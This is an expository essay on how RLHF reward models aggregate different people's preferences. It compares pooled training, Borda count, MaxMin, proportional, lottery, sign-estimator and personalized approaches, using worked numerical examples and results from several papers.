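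*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* offers two better ways to handle uncertainty. When people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the system should leave the question open instead of guessing. Uncertainty should also weaken a "yes" more than a "no", so that unclear evidence that something would harm people can still stop it. Applied to chatbots, the second idea would protect a thinly observed user from replies she might hate, without treating her uncertain likes as dislikes.

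Ordinary reward models give clear preferences less weight than uncertain ones. Under simplifying assumptions about which pairs people compare, Aouad and colleagues show that pooled training multiplies each person's preferences by the average variance of her choices. That variance is 0.24 on a pair where she picks her favourite 60% of the time, but about 0.05 on one where she picks it 95% of the time. Developers would have to reverse this weighting to reward clarity, or remove it to count everyone's interests equally.

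### Little data by choice and little data for lack of access

Suppose two users of the same assistant have each answered only two questions about its replies. One finds the questions annoying and dismisses them. The other reads Tamil, and the questions come only in English. Any rule that weights users only by their amount of data will give these two the same weight.

The contribution argument has some force against a user who could answer more questions but chooses not to. She can't reasonably complain if the system knows less about her tastes than about other people's. The argument has no force against a user who can't respond to the incentive to answer more.

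People may also not answer because they have little at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a 40% minority that cares a lot about a decision and a 60% majority that cares little. If just over a third of the majority stays home, the minority wins, as it would if votes were weighted by stakes. But low turnout can also make the result worse. If half of the minority can't read the ballot, then out of every 100 people, only 20 who care a lot can vote against the 60 who care little.

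The first user's silence is weak evidence of indifference. She may care a great deal about the replies but stay silent to protect her privacy. In an election, people who stay at home have still had an equal chance to vote, and that may be all that fair procedure requires. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think an equal chance isn't always enough, because the purpose of giving people power is to make decisions take account of their interests. A system that estimates preferences can take account of the interests of people who don't answer. The first user accepted a less accurate guess by staying silent, but she didn't agree to a lower weight. The system can keep her at full weight and base its guess on people like her.

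Full weight is not enough for the second user, because the people who answer in English may be a poor guide to what she wants. Translating the questions would give her the choice that the first user already has. For people who can't represent themselves, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose a trustee who is likely to understand their interests. Until the questions are translated, the nearest equivalent could be to recruit annotators who read Tamil and use their answers to estimate hers.

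If a developer can't find out which kind of user someone is, giving her no weight risks a much larger error than giving her full weight. If she doesn't care which reply she gets, her preference is close to zero, so counting it fully barely changes the total. But if she was shut out and one reply is better for her by five units, giving her no weight leaves all five out of the total.

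## When equal weight still leaves a minority outvoted

Suppose a developer gives equal weight to the 100 people in the running example. If the system returns the top-scoring reply, the 20 who prefer the detailed reply still never get it. They would get it only if each of them counted more than four times as much as each of the other 80.

The 20 lose because of the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns everyone's preferences into one decision. Near ties show its effect most clearly. As Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out, a reply that slightly more than half of people prefer wins every time, and if a few people change their minds, the other reply wins every time. (NLHF is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no other model would beat on average. It has the same problem.)

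### Pooled training and the Borda count

Pooled training favours the reply that wins more comparisons when there are only two, but with three or more it can depart from majority rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that it ranks replies by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the others. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted wins match its actual wins. If people compare every pair equally often, a reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins.

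The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit exists.

Suppose 55 people rank three replies A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. A reply earns two points for each first place and one for each second place.

| Reply | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
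|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 |

B wins, although most of the 100 people rank A first and 55 prefer A to B. With C's score set to 0, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A 0.99 and B 1.52. These scores imply that B beats A in 63% of comparisons, but B actually wins 45%.

So a minority can win under pooled training, and in this case the result is easy to defend because everyone gets their first or second choice, whereas choosing A would give 45 people the reply they like least. But Borda count responds to rank, which is only a rough guide to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority then has a little less to read,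 but the others could lose their chance of affording college. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

Borda count also rewards lying. If at least 36 of the 55 pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall below 110 and A would win.

### Which replies people compare

B wins because of its comparisons with C. Without them, A would win, since it beats both B and C 55 to 45. B overtakes A once people compare B with C more than an eighth as often as each of the other pairs. Dropping C would also make A the winner, even though C is nobody's first choice.

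In RLHF, the candidate replies usually come from the starting model. The developer can therefore change which group wins by changing how that model generates replies, without changing the weight of anyone's data.

The reward model's internal representation of text also matters because it determines which replies the model can tell apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of people prefer the first reply to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can fit this cycle, and whichever reply the system picks, two-thirds of people would prefer a particular other one. A coarser representation that can't distinguish the first reply from the third hides the cycle but forces the model to treat those two replies as equally good.

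### Rules that give the minority more

Several other rules would treat the 20 differently. The table applies them to the running example, assuming everyone's preference is equally strong and ignoring the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

| Rule | Chance that one of the 80 gets her choice | Chance that one of the 20 does | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score from pooled training | 100% | 0% | 80% |
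| Sign estimator | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Population-proportional alignment | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Random dictatorship | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| MaxMin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A separate model for each person | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When everyone gets replies from the same model, giving the 20 more means that fewer people get what they want overall.

#### Helping the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose maximising the reward of whichever group is worst off, an idea from egalitarian theories of justice. They first sort people into groups by assigning each person to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices, training each group's model on its members' data, and repeating both steps. They then train the language model in rounds, each time raising the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest.

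This guarantee ignores group size, so a group of 1% would get its choice half the time, just like the 20. Oddly, it also gives a group its choice less often when that group cares more. If the 20 gain five units from a detailed reply and the 80 gain one from a short one, the rule gives detailed replies only a sixth of the time, because that gives both groups the same average gain of 5/6 of a unit.

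These calculations assign zero reward to the reply each group dislikes. Comparisons can't establish a common zero across groups, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices. The constant does affect which group appears worst off, so the developer partly decides whom the rule protects by choosing each group's zero.

In a small experiment, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because the two preferences are compatible, the experiment shows that pooled training can miss a compromise that would suit both groups, but it doesn't show what happens when their preferences conflict.

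The larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate users with different tastes. A pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, 49% when the second group was outnumbered two to one, and 42% at ten to one. After training on ten-to-one data, the language model beat its starting version only 45% to 46% of the time by the second group's standards, compared with 56% to 60% for the MaxMin model. However, Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the MaxMin model on groups of equal size. Its advantage for the second group was only 2 to 8 points over a pooled model that also had equal groups. With 50 test prompts, each of these win rates has a standard error of about 7 points.

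A related approach does not require dividing users into groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of values for each reply, then score the reply by the low end of that range. They tested this on data in which some comparisons favored the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of prompts designed to defeat safety training. One version of their model reduced this to 13%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The test involved conflicting instructions to annotators, but the same method could protect a minority from replies it would hate.

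#### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues' method, population-proportional alignment, is meant to return each reply about as often as people rank it first. Comparisons give only an upper limit on how many people rank a reply first. If 45% of people rank B first, B must win at least 45% of its comparisons against every other reply. The method therefore finds each reply's lowest share of wins against any other reply and returns replies in proportion to those shares. In the example with three replies, the lowest shares are 55% for A, 45% for B and 0% for C, which match the shares of people who rank each one first.

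The match is not always this good. If half of people rank the replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a 50/50 tie, so the method returns each reply a third of the time. The half who want A get it only a third of the time, which is two-thirds of their proportional share, and B is returned just as often although nobody ranks it first. The data would look the same if all six possible rankings were equally common, in which case returning each reply a third of the time would be right. Because of this ambiguity, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share when there are M replies. With ten replies, that limit is a fifth.

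Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Pooled training chose a film that people preferred to a random one 78% of the time, but it gave the supporters of some films nothing. The figure for the proportional method was only 60%, but even the worst-served group got 49% of its proportional share. A setting moves the system gradually from one result towards the other. No setting can fully satisfy both majority rule and proportionality, because a rule that always returns a reply that beats every rival by majority vote gives no share to anyone else's first choice.

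#### Drawing a person at random

Random dictatorship draws one person at random for each question and follows her choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues, who use this lottery to interpret pooled training, prove that nobody can gain by lying about her preferences. A person's answer matters only if the system draws her, and then an honest answer gets her what she wants. The rule is also unanimous, meaning that when everyone has the same preferences, the system chooses what they all most prefer.

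If people's preferences are weighted sums of a fixed set of features, and the developer knows which questions the system will face, a single model can replace the lottery. It can give each person the same average benefit as the lottery, or come as close as the developer likes. The pooled model in the running example already does this at β = 1.

Like a majority vote, the lottery doesn't account for how much people care, so its result can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible choice. On real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the loss was limited, and it was smaller where people agreed more.

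Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider maximising average benefit while keeping everyone above a minimum. This works like giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. On the chatbot data, the minimum removed the worst outcomes but lowered the average, and most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

#### Following the majority on each pair

The sign estimator instead tries to recover the ranking by average benefit, which it does if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. Aouad and colleagues replace the usual loss with one that counts only whether the model puts the chosen reply first, ignoring the size of the gap. In the example with three replies, the order A, B, C agrees with 210 of 300 comparisons and the order B, A, C with 200, so the estimator picks A, whereas Borda count picked B, the favorite of the 45.

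The team tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's survey answers. Ordinary pooled training disagreed with the population's average preferences on 12% to 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%, even though the simulated preferences weren't symmetric. These figures measure how well each method serves the average, so they don't show whether people far from the average did better. In theory, halving the sign estimator's error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for many standard estimators.

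### Small groups are hard to measure

Rules that protect groups depend on estimates of what each group wants or how large it is, and these estimates are worst for people with little data. Suppose a MaxMin system starts with correct reward models for the 80 and the 20, and each person's answer fits her own group's model 70% of the time and the other's 30%. After one answer each, the system would assign 14 of the 20 to the minority group, along with 24 of the 80. Most of that group would then be people from the majority, and retraining would shift its reward model towards the majority's preferences. With 15 answers each, the group would have about 19 real members and 4 others.

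Sorting people into more groups can make the estimates worse. When Aouad and colleagues applied the same sorting method to people who had each made five comparisons, using two groups gave better estimates of average preferences than pooling everyone, but using three or five gave worse estimates than using two. They suggest that splitting the data made each estimate noisier, or that the procedure settled on a poor solution.

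Proportional rules can also restore the advantage of people who contribute many comparisons. In the earlier example, 40 people supplied 400 of the 520 comparisons. Population-proportional alignment would return their favourite 77% of the time unless the developer first gave each person equal weight.

The system also penalises replies with little data because it uses the lowest share. A reply that would tie with each of 19 rivals will have a lowest observed share of about 47% on average if it has 1,000 comparisons against each, but about 22% if it has ten. Shares based on fewer comparisons vary more, so the lowest tends to be further below 50%. The system would show the reply less than half as often only because it had less data. Replies that only a small group wants may appear in few comparisons.

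The tests have similar gaps. Wojtowicz and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than 20 responses, which reduced the chatbot dataset from over 3,000 annotators to 2,387. Data were thin even for those who remained. The team randomly split each person's answers in half and used each set of halves to estimate how each person's participation affected everyone else. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39.

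### Separate models for separate people

Personalization removes the conflict over reply length by giving the 80 short replies and the 20 detailed ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that this helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. It cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language models. But the benefit depends on the data, since personal rewards made no measurable difference on PRISM or Community Alignment.

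A separate model also gives its user something close to the average reply until it has learned what she wants. The paper recommends letting users state preferences that override the system's guesses. This especially helps low-activity users, because they could choose "detailed replies" in a menu without first supplying dozens of comparisons.

The paper proposes personalizing style, tone, length, format and level of expertise, while keeping factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties the same for everyone. It recommends safeguards for sensitive or value-laden topics, where a system that adapts to its users might reinforce their existing views or manipulate them. Critics of personalization also worry that nobody could audit a system that behaves differently for each user. In response, the paper proposes letting replies vary only within fixed limits.

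Someone still has to set those limits, and people disagree about them. The 20 might be able to choose how long the chatbot's replies to them are but still be outvoted on which requests it refuses. Other decisions can't vary by person at all. For example, a donated kidney can go to only one patient, even if some of the people consulted would have chosen another.

### When a minority should stay outvoted

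On questions of fact, a minority has no claim to a share of the replies. If 20% of people believe the wrong dose of a medicine is correct, a proportional rule would recommend that dose to one user in five. The same applies to preferences for harming others. If 1% of users wanted replies that demean other people, and MaxMin treated them as a group with equal stakes, it would produce such replies half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise Borda count for giving too little weight to strong preferences, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

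A lottery may also mean that two people who ask the same question about a refund policy or an exam rule get different answers. Most people would probably rather be outvoted on how the chatbot handles such questions than have its answers vary at random.

The case for majority rule is also stronger when different people lose on different questions. If each person has an independent 20% chance of being in the minority on each of ten questions, she wins eight on average and has about a one in ten million chance of losing all ten. If the same 20% of people are in the minority every time, they lose all ten. The vote on each question is 80 to 20 in both cases, so a developer can tell the cases apart only by recording who gave each answer.
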